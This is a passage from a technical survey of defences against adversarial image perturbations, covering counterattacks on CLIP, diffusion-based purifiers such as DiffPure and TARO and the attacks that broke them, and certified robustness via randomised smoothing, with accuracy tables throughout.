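|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.51% | 2.70% | 0.09% |
| Random noise | 61.61% | 3.86% | 0.06% |
| Anti-adversary | 57.35% | 12.01% | 0.53% |
| Hedge defence | 56.62% | 13.81% | 1.19% |
| Averaging over nine flipped and cropped views | 61.79% | 33.28% | 7.79% |
| Counterattack, two steps | 59.75% | 39.17% | – |
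| Counterattack, five steps | 55.99% | – | 20.63% |

At 1/255, the best adversarially fine-tuned encoder in the comparison scored 28.76% on attacked images and 42.30% on clean ones, so the counterattack appears better on both.

Results varied widely between datasets. On ImageNet, the counterattack lowered clean accuracy from 59.69% to 49.39% with two steps and to 34.00% with five. One of the largest gains in robustness was on PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images, where robust accuracy at 1/255 rose from 0.08% to 52.85%. CLIP classifies only 52.02% of the clean PCAM images correctly, about the same as guessing. In a two-class task, moving an image away from the wrong answer leaves only the right one, so this gain is not evidence that the repair recovered any information about the tissue. The PCAM gain accounts for about 3.3 points of the 36.5-point rise in the average.

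The anti-adversary result is also odd, because making the classifier more confident in its current label should not correct a wrong one. The gain of more than nine points may come from steps large enough to overshoot and accidentally disrupt the perturbation. The same effect could explain some of the counterattack's gain.

### Whether the attacks on CLIP went through the defence

The attacker in these experiments knew the encoder's weights but not about the counterattack. Xing and colleagues also added the counterattack to adversarially fine-tuned encoders, where it raised accuracy at 1/255 by 2 to 14 points against an attacker with the same knowledge.

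Their supplement describes how an adaptive attack could work. The attacker approximates the counterattack with a single step from random noise $n$,

$$R(x) \approx x + n + \eta\, \nabla_r \|e(x + r) - e(x)\|_2 \,\big|_{r = n}$$

and uses PGD to raise the classification loss of $R(x)$ instead of $x$. Xing and colleagues say that this may break the defence, but they report no results for it. The real counterattack has only two to five steps, so an attacker could probably differentiate through all of them and average over the noise with EOT. Until someone runs such an attack, 39.17% is the accuracy against an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Closed-loop control also protected a network with almost no robustness, and most of its apparent gain disappeared under an adaptive attack.

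An attacker could also exploit the threshold by adding a term to the PGD loss that rewards a high $\tau$. A misclassified image with a $\tau$ of at least 0.2 skips the counterattack and receives only random noise, which by itself left CLIP with 3.86% accuracy at 1/255. Raising the threshold would make this attack harder but reduce accuracy on clean images, which fell to an average of 47.75% at a threshold of 0.4.

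## Purifying with generative models

Most of the repairs described so far take their signal from the classifier or from a network trained with it. A generative model offers a separate source. Engineers train it on clean pictures until it can produce new ones like them, and in the process it learns roughly how likely any given picture is. A defender can then look for an image that is both likely and close to the one that arrived:

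$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \; \frac{\|x - x'\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} - \lambda \log p(x)$$

The first term penalises large changes to the incoming image $x'$. The second penalises images that the model gives a low probability $p(x)$, and $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between the two terms. Computing $-\log p(x)$ requires no label, so this is another form of natural supervision, and the same purifier can be used before any classifier.

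The formula does not refer to the correct class. The repair works if the likely images near an attacked image of a cat also show cats, and the measured distances between classes suggest that they nearly always do. But the defender has only a neural network's estimate of $p(x)$, and an attacker can search for inputs where that estimate is poor.

### From GANs to diffusion models

Two purifiers from 2018, Defense-GAN and PixelDefend, introduced many researchers to the idea. Defense-GAN uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. It searches for the numbers that produce the picture closest to the incoming image, then passes that picture to the classifier instead. PixelDefend uses a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and moves pixels towards more likely values. In their retest that year, Athalye and colleagues circumvented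 PixelDefend and partly circumvented Defense-GAN.

Later purifiers used the score, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, the direction in which a small change to an image most increases its likelihood. The purifier of Yoon and colleagues (2021) adds noise to an image and then follows a network's estimate of the score. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) lists its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 70.01% under BPDA with EOT, but 37.27% under PGD with EOT. Croce and colleagues had already measured 33.7%, the highest figure among the four defences in their study that protected a model with little or no robustness of its own.

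### How DiffPure repairs an image

Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known diffusion purifier, DiffPure, in 2022. The network inside a diffusion model learns from clean images mixed with noise. It receives a noisy image and the noise level $t$, and predicts the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$. DiffPure uses a trained model without changing it:

1. Choose a noise level $t^*$ and mix the incoming image with random noise $\epsilon$:

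$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\, x' + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_{t^*}}\, \epsilon$$

2. Use the network to estimate the noise in the current image, remove a little of it, and add a smaller amount of fresh noise $z$:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} \left( x_t - \frac{1 - \alpha_t}{\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}}\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \right) + \sigma_t z$$

3. Repeat step 2 until $t = 0$, then classify the result.

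The number $\bar\alpha_t$ gives the strength of the original image at level $t$. It starts close to 1 and falls to almost 0 at the last level, where only noise is left. The number $\alpha_t$ gives how much survives a single noising step, and $\sigma_t$ sets the size of the fresh noise.

A common choice for CIFAR-10 is noise level 100 out of 1,000. Under the usual noise schedule, $\bar\alpha_{100}$ is about 0.90, which gives the noise a standard deviation of about 0.16 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. This is five times the attacker's budget of 8/255, so the noise masks the perturbation in any one pixel.

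The noise hides the perturbation without erasing it. Yuezhang and Wei measured an average perturbation length of 1.08, which shrinks to about 1.02 in the noisy image. Along the direction of the perturbation, the noise typically moves the image by only 0.16, so the perturbation is more than six times the noise's standard deviation in that direction. As in the cat-and-dog classifier, aligned changes outweigh random ones. The outcome depends on what the denoising network does with the remaining perturbation.

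### How much noise to add

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, quote a formula for the images that an ideal diffusion model would return:

$$P(\hat{x} \mid x') \propto p(\hat{x}) \, \exp\!\left( - \frac{\bar\alpha_{t^*} \|\hat{x} - x'\|_2^2}{2(1 - \bar\alpha_{t^*})} \right)$$

Taking the negative logarithm gives the same two terms as the formula at the start of this section, and the noise level sets the penalty for moving away from the incoming image $x'$. Between noise levels 50 and 150, the factor $\bar\alpha/(1-\bar\alpha)$ falls from about 33 to 3.7, so the penalty becomes about nine times weaker.

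If the purifier adds little noise, it returns an image very close to the attacked one and may keep the perturbation. Adding a lot of noise can remove the perturbation, but may also remove the details that distinguish one class from another, so that the purifier returns a realistic image of a different class.

Experiments show this trade-off on clean images. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) report that DiffPure's clean accuracy fell from 91.03% at 7.5% of the full noise schedule to 89.02% at 10%. Results for attacked images are less consistent. *ADBM* (2024) reports that robust accuracy kept rising as the noise increased, whereas Kang and colleagues found that a moderate amount was best because the purifier introduced too many errors at high levels.

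The number of denoising steps also matters. In *ADBM*, cutting the steps from 100 to 10 lowered robust accuracy from 45.83% to 41.02% and clean accuracy from 90.49% to 84.77%. With DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise while denoising, the same cut lowered clean accuracy by less than two points and robust accuracy hardly at all.

### The first re-evaluations

The DiffPure paper reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255 and an ordinary classifier applied to the purified images. That accuracy would have put DiffPure close to the best adversarially trained networks. The paper estimated the attack's gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second differential equation instead of storing every purification step.

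Kang and colleagues lowered the figure to 46.88%. They used gradient checkpointing to differentiate through the purifier, and added a second objective to the attack. This objective pushes the images in the denoising process away from the noisy images at the same noise levels, so that the purifier reconstructs the picture badly. It supplies a training signal at many points in the process, which they hoped would help where the classification gradient vanished or exploded. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, their attack lowered the accuracy of a purified ResNet-50 from 40.93% to 28.13%.

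The extra objective may not have been necessary, since better gradients probably account for most of the drop. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, recommended PGD with full gradients and EOT. Yuezhang and Wei report Lee and Kim's result for DiffPure as 46.84%, and *ADBM* gives a third estimate for the same defence, 45.83%.

Kassis and colleagues later tested this by running Kang and colleagues' attack with and without its extra objective, using the same corrected gradient code. On CIFAR-10 with DiffPure, the two versions were equally strong when the defence took a majority vote. On ImageNet, with a different classifier, the extra objective weakened the attack by 9.4 points.

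### Trying the same image again

DiffPure draws new random numbers each time, so it may repair an image on one attempt and fail on the next. An attacker who needs to succeed only once, for example to log in to an account, can keep submitting the same image. If each repair fails independently with probability $q$, the chance of at least one failure in $M$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - q)^M$$

For $q = 0.1$ and ten attempts, this is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. A test that purifies each image once would usually count such an image as safe.

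In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) purified each attacked image ten times. With DiffPure and perturbations of up to 8/255, 46.3% of images received the right label on some runs and a wrong one on others. They calculated that testing each image once overstated robustness by 17.9 percentage points when an attacker could submit the same image ten times.

Some of this risk exists without an attacker. On clean images, DiffPure was right 90.98% of the time on average, but only 76.56% of images received the right label in all ten runs. If every image had the same 9% chance of failure, only 39% would have been labeled correctly in all ten. The failures were therefore concentrated in a minority of difficult images. So the 65% calculation applies to an image whose repair fails 10% of the time, not to a dataset with an average failure rate of 10%.

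Wang and colleagues also argued that EOT is poorly suited to diffusion purifiers because a perturbation that works under one draw of the random numbers may do nothing under another. Averaging the gradients from both draws can then produce a direction that works for neither. Their attack, DiffHammer, estimates which draws a single perturbation could defeat at once and gives the gradients from those draws more weight. At a budget of 4/255, it reduced DiffPure's average accuracy to 66.62%, compared with 69.80% for PGD with EOT, and needed about a fifth as many steps to get near its best result. The share of images classified correctly after all ten purifications fell to 35.16%, compared with 41.02% for PGD with EOT.

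The risk from resubmission depends on the application. A login system can lock an account after a few failures, but a spam filter or a scanner for illegal images often has no record of earlier attempts, so the sender can retry as often as they like.

### Whether gradients steer the diffusion model

Researchers had often assumed that the diffusion model was a fixed preprocessor that moves images back towards natural ones, and that an attacker could at best find a perturbation that survived it. Kassis and colleagues argue that an attack with accurate gradients targets the diffusion model itself and makes it generate the adversarial image.

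The chain rule shows why this is plausible. The attacker has to change the purifier's output, which depends at every denoising step on the network's prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$. Like any other network, this one responds to small changes in its input, and a slightly different prediction at one step changes the input to the next. The attacker looks for a perturbation whose effects build up over the steps until the classifier mislabels the final image. The guarantee that the purifier returns natural images assumes a perfect estimate of the score, and the attacker finds inputs where the estimate is wrong.

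Kassis and colleagues state this as a theorem in which the attack "optimizes" the diffusion model's parameters. Their notation lets the parameters depend on the input, but the actual weights never change. The theorem shows that an attacker who controls the input influences the whole path of purification, which follows from treating the purifier and the classifier as one function. It doesn't quantify how much influence a budget of 8/255 allows, so the evidence that these defences collapse has to come from experiments.

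For those experiments, they first corrected several faults in earlier attack code. Some programs rounded the time steps differently on the forward and backward passes, so they computed the gradient of a slightly different purifier. Others purified EOT samples one at a time and therefore used very few. For guided purifiers, which use the original image to steer each denoising step, the programs also left out part of the path by which the input affects the result.

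They tested DiffPure and a guided purifier called GDMP on 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with ten purifications per evaluation:

| Purifier and attack | Accuracy if one failure in ten counts | Accuracy by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure, full gradients | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP, BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP, full gradients | 7.03% | 16.8% |

The middle column overstates the danger from ten resubmissions. The attack ran for up to 100 steps, checked ten purifications at each, and stopped at the first failure, so each image had up to 1,000 chances to fail.

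Kassis and colleagues also ran DiffHammer with their corrected gradients. Under majority voting, it beat the standard attack by three images out of 256 on DiffPure and was 8.6 points worse on GDMP. They take this as evidence against dividing random draws into vulnerable and invulnerable ones, since a good enough gradient can steer most of them. The result shows that DiffHammer's weighting is unnecessary here, but it doesn't show that random draws have all the same weaknesses.

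### Voting over several repairs

Kassis and colleagues propose replacing a single purification with majority voting. The defender purifies the image several times, classifies each result, and returns the most common label. If each of ten purifications independently fails 10% of the time, the chance that at least six fail is about one in 7,000, but it rises to 63% if each fails 60% of the time. Voting therefore protects images for which purification usually works and does little for those for which it usually fails.

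DiffPure's 39.45% under this rule is the most informative figure in the table, because a majority of failures is much less likely to occur by chance than a single failure. Du and colleagues' exact-gradient test of a diffusion purifier gave a similar 41.8%. The ordinary classifier behind the purifier has almost no robustness, so purification does add protection. But DiffPure protects slightly fewer images than the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, and the vote makes it ten times as slow.

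Kassis and colleagues then defeated the vote with a low-frequency perturbation. Ordinary attacks change each pixel almost independently of its neighbours, and the purifier's noise disrupts these fine patterns. The low-frequency attack instead passes the image through a chain of smoothing filters, which spread each change over neighbouring pixels. The filters' weights can be adjusted separately at each pixel, and the attack optimises them together with a direct change to the pixels. It limits the total change using LPIPS, a measure of perceived similarity, with a threshold that earlier work had found hard to notice.

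With 128 votes on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy was at most 3.13%. On ImageNet, with eight votes, it was zero for all three classifiers tested. This attack has no $\ell_\infty$ budget, so its results aren't comparable with figures for 8/255. They also aren't evidence that adversarial training works better than purification, since an adversarially trained classifier had only 0.78% accuracy under the same attack.

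### Compression, randomness and geometry

Yuezhang and Wei found that purified images end up further from the originals than attacked images do, so the purifier must help in some way other than moving images closer to the originals. One suggestion, also found in DiffPure's theory, is that purification makes attacked images, as a group, resemble clean ones. Yuezhang and Wei confirmed that it does, using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images. But when they compared samplers and noise levels, a smaller distance did not reliably go with higher robust accuracy.

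They divide the measured robustness into two parts: what remains when the attacker and the defence use the same random numbers, and what the randomness adds.

The random numbers used in purification have a very large effect on the output. Yuezhang and Wei took many slightly altered copies of a picture, at an average distance of about 1.00 from their centre. Purifying them all with the same random numbers reduced that distance to 0.24. When they purified a single picture repeatedly with different random numbers, the results were an average of 3.28 from their centre. By Yuezhang and Wei's measure, the randomness accounted for about 170 times as much variation in the output as the small changes to the input.

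The first effect is compression. For fixed random numbers $\xi$, they measured the compression rate

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\|f_\xi(x + \eta) - f_\xi(x)\|_2}{\|\eta\|_2}$$

where $\eta$ is a small random change. A rate of 0.25 means that two nearby images are a quarter as far apart after purification. The purified picture may lie far from the original, but its neighbours move with it and end up close together, so fewer of them cross a decision boundary. They compared this rate with accuracy under PGD at 8/255, with the random numbers fixed:

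| Noise level | Compression rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.420 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

The relationship held across samplers. A version that skips the initial noise and only runs the denoising steps had a compression rate of 0.195 at level 100, and its robust accuracy was 34.9%, almost the same as for the full process at level 150.

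A rate of 0.231 would shrink a perturbation of 8/255 to the equivalent of less than 2/255, which is still enough to fool many ordinary classifiers. An attacker can probably preserve more of the perturbation, because the rate is an average over random directions. Yuezhang and Wei's analysis indicates that diffusion models compress changes that make a picture look unnatural and largely preserve changes that lead to another natural picture, so an attacker with good gradients would choose directions that the model preserves.

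The second part of the robustness depends on geometry. Yuezhang and Wei model the harmful perturbations around an image as a cap on a sphere. A perturbation works if it points close enough to the worst direction, and its other components hardly matter. To test this on an undefended classifier, they took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and gradually rotated a random perturbation towards an adversarial one. Accuracy usually stayed high and then dropped sharply.

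For DiffPure, each set of random numbers has its own cap. Attacks made for two different sets had an average cosine similarity of 0.08, and an EOT attack had a similarity of 0.17 to the best attack on one fixed set. The less an attack resembled the best one, the higher the defence's accuracy. At noise level 100, accuracy was 59.3% under EOT and 23.7% with fixed random numbers, a difference attributed to gradient masking by randomness.

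That probably overstates the contribution of randomness, since other groups' EOT attacks had already lowered DiffPure to about 46%. It's also debatable whether all of that contribution is masking, because an attacker who gets one attempt and can't predict the random numbers faces a real obstacle. Resubmission weakens that obstacle, since each attempt draws new numbers and the perturbation may work with some of them, whereas compression helps on every attempt.

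### How TARO combines noise levels

A newer family of defences returns to the optimisation at the start of this section, adjusting an image's pixels step by step to make it more likely under a diffusion model, instead of noising the image and denoising it along one long path. Wesego and Rooshenas's TARO uses two or three noise levels at every step. Denoising a lightly noised copy keeps the details but may also keep the perturbation. Adding more noise should remove more of the perturbation but makes the result blurrier.

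The two-level version works like this:

1. Start from the incoming image and choose a low and a high noise level.
2. Add fresh noise to one copy at each level, and denoise each copy in a single step. Call the results $u_f$ (fine) and $u_c$ (coarse).
3. Combine them into a target:

$$x_{\text{target}} = u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

4. Move the current image a small step towards the target.
5. Repeat, 20 times in the main CIFAR-10 tests, with the noise levels falling towards zero.

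When $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, the target lies between the two estimates. TARO uses $\gamma = 1.4$, so the target is $1.4\,u_f - 0.4\,u_c$, which lies beyond the fine estimate, away from the coarse one.

For example, suppose a pixel's true value is 0.70, the coarse estimate blurs it to 0.60, and the fine estimate blurs it to 0.67. The target is then $0.60 + 1.4 \times 0.07$, or about 0.70. If both estimates are off in the same direction and the coarse one is further off, extrapolating from the coarse estimate past the fine one cancels most of the error.

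The same step magnifies random errors. If the two estimates have independent errors of equal variance, the target's error variance is $1.4^2 + 0.4^2$, or about 2.1, times that of either estimate. The step could magnify the perturbation too. If the fine estimate keeps half of the perturbation and the coarse one keeps a fifth, the target keeps 62%. The extrapolation therefore does more to explain how TARO recovers detail than how it removes an attack. The removal would have to come mostly from the denoising itself.

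To control the random errors, Wesego and Rooshenas add an optional consistency term that penalises disagreement between the denoised copies:

$$L = \|x_{\text{target}} - x\|_2^2 + \lambda_{\text{cons}} \|u_f - u_c\|_2^2$$

The first term treats the target as fixed. The second favors an image that produces the same denoiser output at both noise levels, much as the equivariance repair favors features that agree across transformations.

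They measured the effect of $\gamma$ with PGD and EOT on CIFAR-10, using an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5:

| $\gamma$ | Consistency term | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 82.28% | 73.56% | 57.48% |
| 1.0 | No | 91.46% | 85.93% | 63.40% |
| 1.5 | No | 93.09% | 87.04% | 69.33% |
| 1.5 | Yes | 92.77% | 87.82% | 89.05% |
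| 3.0 | No | 91.46% | 55.79% | 66.27% |

A moderate extrapolation gave the best results, and a strong one reduced accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack by more than 30 points. The consistency term made little difference under the $\ell_\infty$ attack but raised accuracy by almost 20 points under the $\ell_2$ attack.

Another version, TARO-AA, adds a second network that learns what adversarial perturbations look like from attacks the defender generates. It favours repairs where the difference between the incoming and repaired images resembles such a perturbation. This requires information that a diffusion model alone can't provide.

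### Gradients that the software leaves out

Wesego and Rooshenas warn that defences of this kind are easy to test incorrectly. Suppose each repair step moves an image $z_t$ down the gradient of some loss $L_g$:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\, \nabla L_g(z_t)$$

An attacker who back-propagates through this step needs its derivative, which is

$$\frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial z_t} = I - \eta\, \nabla^2 L_g(z_t)$$

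where $I$ is the identity matrix. The last term contains second derivatives. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, does not keep the information needed to compute them unless the programmer asks for it. By default, the attack treats the repair as a constant added to the image and cannot see how a different input would have changed it. The program reports no error, and the attack looks as if it covers the whole defence. EOT doesn't help, because it averages gradients that all lack the same term.

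Wesego and Rooshenas use the example of CLIPure, a 2025 purifier for the image-text model CLIP. One version repairs an image by optimising a cosine similarity in CLIP's feature space, and the other uses a diffusion-based loss. CLIPure's designers had reported robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Both figures fell to 0.0% when Wesego and Rooshenas kept the second derivatives in the attack's gradient calculation. The original test had left them out, so its results mostly reflected incorrect gradients through the defence.

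Kassis and colleagues found the same fault in tests of *MimicDiffusion* (2024). To keep a perturbation in the input from disturbing the whole generation process, this defence starts from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as guidance. The input therefore affects the result only through gradients computed during the repair, so an attack without second derivatives has no useful path from the output back to the input. The reported accuracy was 92.67%. With the missing derivatives restored and 128 purifications per image, accuracy was 25.78% by majority vote, and only 2.73% of images had no failures across all 128.

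Each of these corrections comes from a single group, but the sizes of the drops make small differences in settings an unlikely explanation.

### Tests of TARO

All the published figures for TARO discussed here come from its designers. In these CIFAR-10 tests, they put the purifier in front of a classifier with ordinary training, and used 512 images per trial unless the table gives a smaller number:

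| Attack | TARO, two levels | TARO-AA, two levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.41% | 92.61% |
| PGD with EOT, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 88.27% | 86.91% |
| PGD with EOT, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 69.21% | 88.19% |
| BPDA with EOT, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 88.90% | 92.49% |
| AutoAttack with full gradients, 128 images | 71.09% | 87.50% |
| DiffBreak's low-frequency attack, 64 images, three trials | – | 90.10% |

The headline accuracy of 88.27% was measured against a PGD attack that used a one-step approximation of the gradient through the purification. When AutoAttack differentiated through every step, accuracy fell to 71.09%. That is still high for an ordinary classifier with a purifier in front, but it is below the 73.71% of the best adversarially trained network and slightly below the 74.22% that Score-Opt-O, an older optimisation-based purifier, achieved in the same test.

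The $\ell_2$ result also suggests that the PGD attack was too weak. Every other purifier in the comparison was more accurate under the $\ell_2$ attack than under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, but plain TARO was 19 points less accurate. Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that $\ell_2$ perturbations are harder for TARO to remove because they are smoother and more spread out. But a perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each by only 0.009, well within the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, so the $\ell_\infty$ attack could have used the same perturbation and apparently failed to find it.

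TARO-AA held up much better under full gradients. If independent attacks confirmed its 87.50% accuracy, a purifier would have beaten adversarial training by almost 14 points while keeping clean accuracy above 90%. Its BPDA result gives some reason for caution. That attack lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points from the 92.88% measured on clean images in the same test, so it provides little evidence that the defence is robust. The consistency version has no result under full gradients, so it's unclear how much of its 20-point gain under $\ell_2$ attacks would remain.

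The same attack reduced the accuracy of a DiffPure-style purifier with the same diffusion model to 0.0%, which independently supports Kassis and colleagues' finding about that defence. For TARO-AA, the attacker averaged over 20 random purifications at each step, whereas Kassis and colleagues had used 128 on CIFAR-10. TARO-AA kept 94.7% accuracy against perturbations made for the DiffPure-style purifier, so the direct attack on TARO-AA exploited some weaknesses that those perturbations did not.

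Wesego and Rooshenas also checked whether treating the target as fixed during the repair was hiding gradients from the attacker. When they removed that shortcut, plain TARO's accuracy under PGD fell by less than two points. This rules out one cause of gradient masking, but the drop under full AutoAttack suggests that the one-step approximation is another.

The obvious next test would be longer attacks with more random samples, but these require a lot of computation. Five repair steps on 128 images take 1.38 seconds on an A100, a high-end graphics card. With 20 steps and 20 random purifications per image, the defence would need roughly 0.9 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and an attacker has to run that computation and differentiate through it at every step of the attack.

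## Denoising with a proof of robustness

A measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, and better attacks have lowered it for most purifiers. Randomised smoothing provides a lower bound. It classifies many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. A theorem guarantees that no perturbation shorter than a certain length can change that answer. Adding a denoiser before the classifier makes this a purification defence with a proof of robustness.

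### The vote and its radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c} \; P\big(f(x + n) = c\big), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $n$ is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each pixel value with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose $f$ gives class $A$ to a noisy copy of $x$ with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is more than one half. Then $g$ returns $A$ for every image $x + \delta$ with

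$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 1.28, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the certified radius is about 0.64.

To see why this holds, suppose 90% of the noisy copies around $x$ get the label $A$, and an attacker adds $\delta$. The copies now scatter around $x + \delta$. The defender knows nothing else about $f$, so has to assume that the images it labels differently lie where $\delta$ will reach the most of them. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst arrangement puts all of them behind a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. For 10% of the copies to fall behind it, the boundary has to be 1.28 standard deviations from $x$, a distance of 0.64. After the attack, the share of copies still labelled $A$ is

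$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

A perturbation of length 0.5 lowers $A$'s share of the votes from 90% to 61%, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to half. In any other arrangement, $A$ would lose fewer votes. The radius is the largest that anyone could prove from $p$ and $\sigma$ alone, since $f$ might be this worst case.

The linear cat-and-dog classifier is such a case. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the noisy copies of the clean cat picture have scores with a mean of +0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.32, so about 90% of them score above zero. The formula gives a radius of 0.63, which is exactly the distance from the picture to the decision boundary. The attack that lowered the score to −0.23 has a Euclidean length of 0.99, so the certificate does not cover it.

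### Counting the votes

For a neural network, nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label, $A$.
2. Classify $N$ new copies, usually 10,000 or 100,000, and count how many get the label $A$.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on the true probability that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return $A$ and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

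About 90.3% of 100,000 copies have to agree to give a bound of 0.9. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all $N$ copies agree, the bound is only $0.001^{1/N}$. For ten copies this is 0.501, which gives a radius of almost zero. The radius can reach 3.2$\sigma$ with 10,000 copies and 3.8$\sigma$ with 100,000.

The theorem allows $f$ to be random, so it also applies to a majority vote over several runs of a purifier such as DiffPure. But the ten-vote version that Kassis and colleagues tested has far too few votes for a useful certificate.

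Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that this procedure labels correctly with a radius of at least $r$.

### Where the denoiser comes in

Certifying a large radius requires $f$ to classify very noisy images correctly, but ordinary networks classify them poorly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead put a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier. The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so $f$ can be a denoiser followed by a classifier. Adding the denoiser to an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%.

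This denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added, which is easier than removing a perturbation that an attacker designed, as the purifiers described so far try to do. The perturbation may well survive the denoising or disturb it, but the guarantee still holds, because the theorem limits how much the vote can change whatever function is applied to the noisy image.

Salman and colleagues got better certificates by training the denoiser to preserve the classifier's prediction as well as the pixels, although this left strange artefacts in the denoised images. For a classifier whose weights are hidden, they trained the denoiser using other networks and reached a certified accuracy of 31%. They also put their denoisers in front of four commercial image-recognition services.

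Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a published diffusion model. Smoothing adds noise to the image at full strength, while a diffusion model expects a faded image, so they look for the noise level $t$ at which the two match:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1 - \bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}$$

Carlini and colleagues multiply the noisy image by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, run the diffusion network once to estimate the clean image, and classify the result. DiffPure instead takes many small steps and adds fresh noise at each. They found that this produces sharper images that more often show the wrong object, because the model adds details that weren't in the original. The added noise, rather than the number of steps, seems to cause these errors. A sampler that adds no noise and runs the network 35 times per image raised one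 CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 64.0% to 73.0% on images denoised from $\sigma = 0.5$.

### Certified accuracies so far

These are ImageNet results at four $\ell_2$ radii. Each figure uses whichever noise level works best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole row:

| Defence | Copies | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, classifier trained on noise | 100,000 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
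| Carlini and colleagues, diffusion denoiser | 10,000 | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, diffusion denoiser and retrained classifier | 10,000 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The last row comes from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025). A diffusion model never estimates the noise perfectly, so the classifier receives pictures slightly different from those it was trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues use gradient steps like those of PGD to search for the noise that makes this mismatch most harmful, then train the classifier on the resulting pictures.

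Their figures are the highest in the table, but they come from only 100 images, so the 74% has a standard error of more than four points. For comparison, they fine-tuned a classifier on ordinary denoised images, and it certified 68% at radius 0.5, or six fewer images.

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 35.5% at 1.0, using 100,000 noisy copies of each of the 10,000 test images. Hedayatnia and colleagues report 62.8% and 46.6% at the same radii, using 10,000 copies of each of 500 images.

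Adding more noise (a larger $\sigma$) allows larger certified radii but makes the classifier less accurate. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses $\sigma$ separately for each image. An attacker could try to change that choice, so the method also smooths and certifies the network that makes it. The final radius is the smaller of that network's certified radius and the classifier's.

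The benefit on ImageNet is modest. With 10,000 copies, their fine-tuned system certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. In their own tests, Carlini and colleagues' method with a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 did better at the first two radii, with 64.4% and 52.4%, but certified nothing at 2.0. With a $\sigma$ of 1.0, it certified 24.0% at that radius. Choosing the noise for each image therefore helps a defender who needs one system for all radii, but not one who knows in advance how large the attacker's perturbation can be.

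### How little of the usual budget a certificate covers

The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image with a Euclidean length of up to $\frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, which a certificate with a radius of 0.64 does not cover. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) explains that dividing an $\ell_2$ radius by the square root of the number of values in the image converts it into an $\ell_\infty$ radius. A radius of 0.64 therefore guarantees the label only against changes of just under 3/255 per value.

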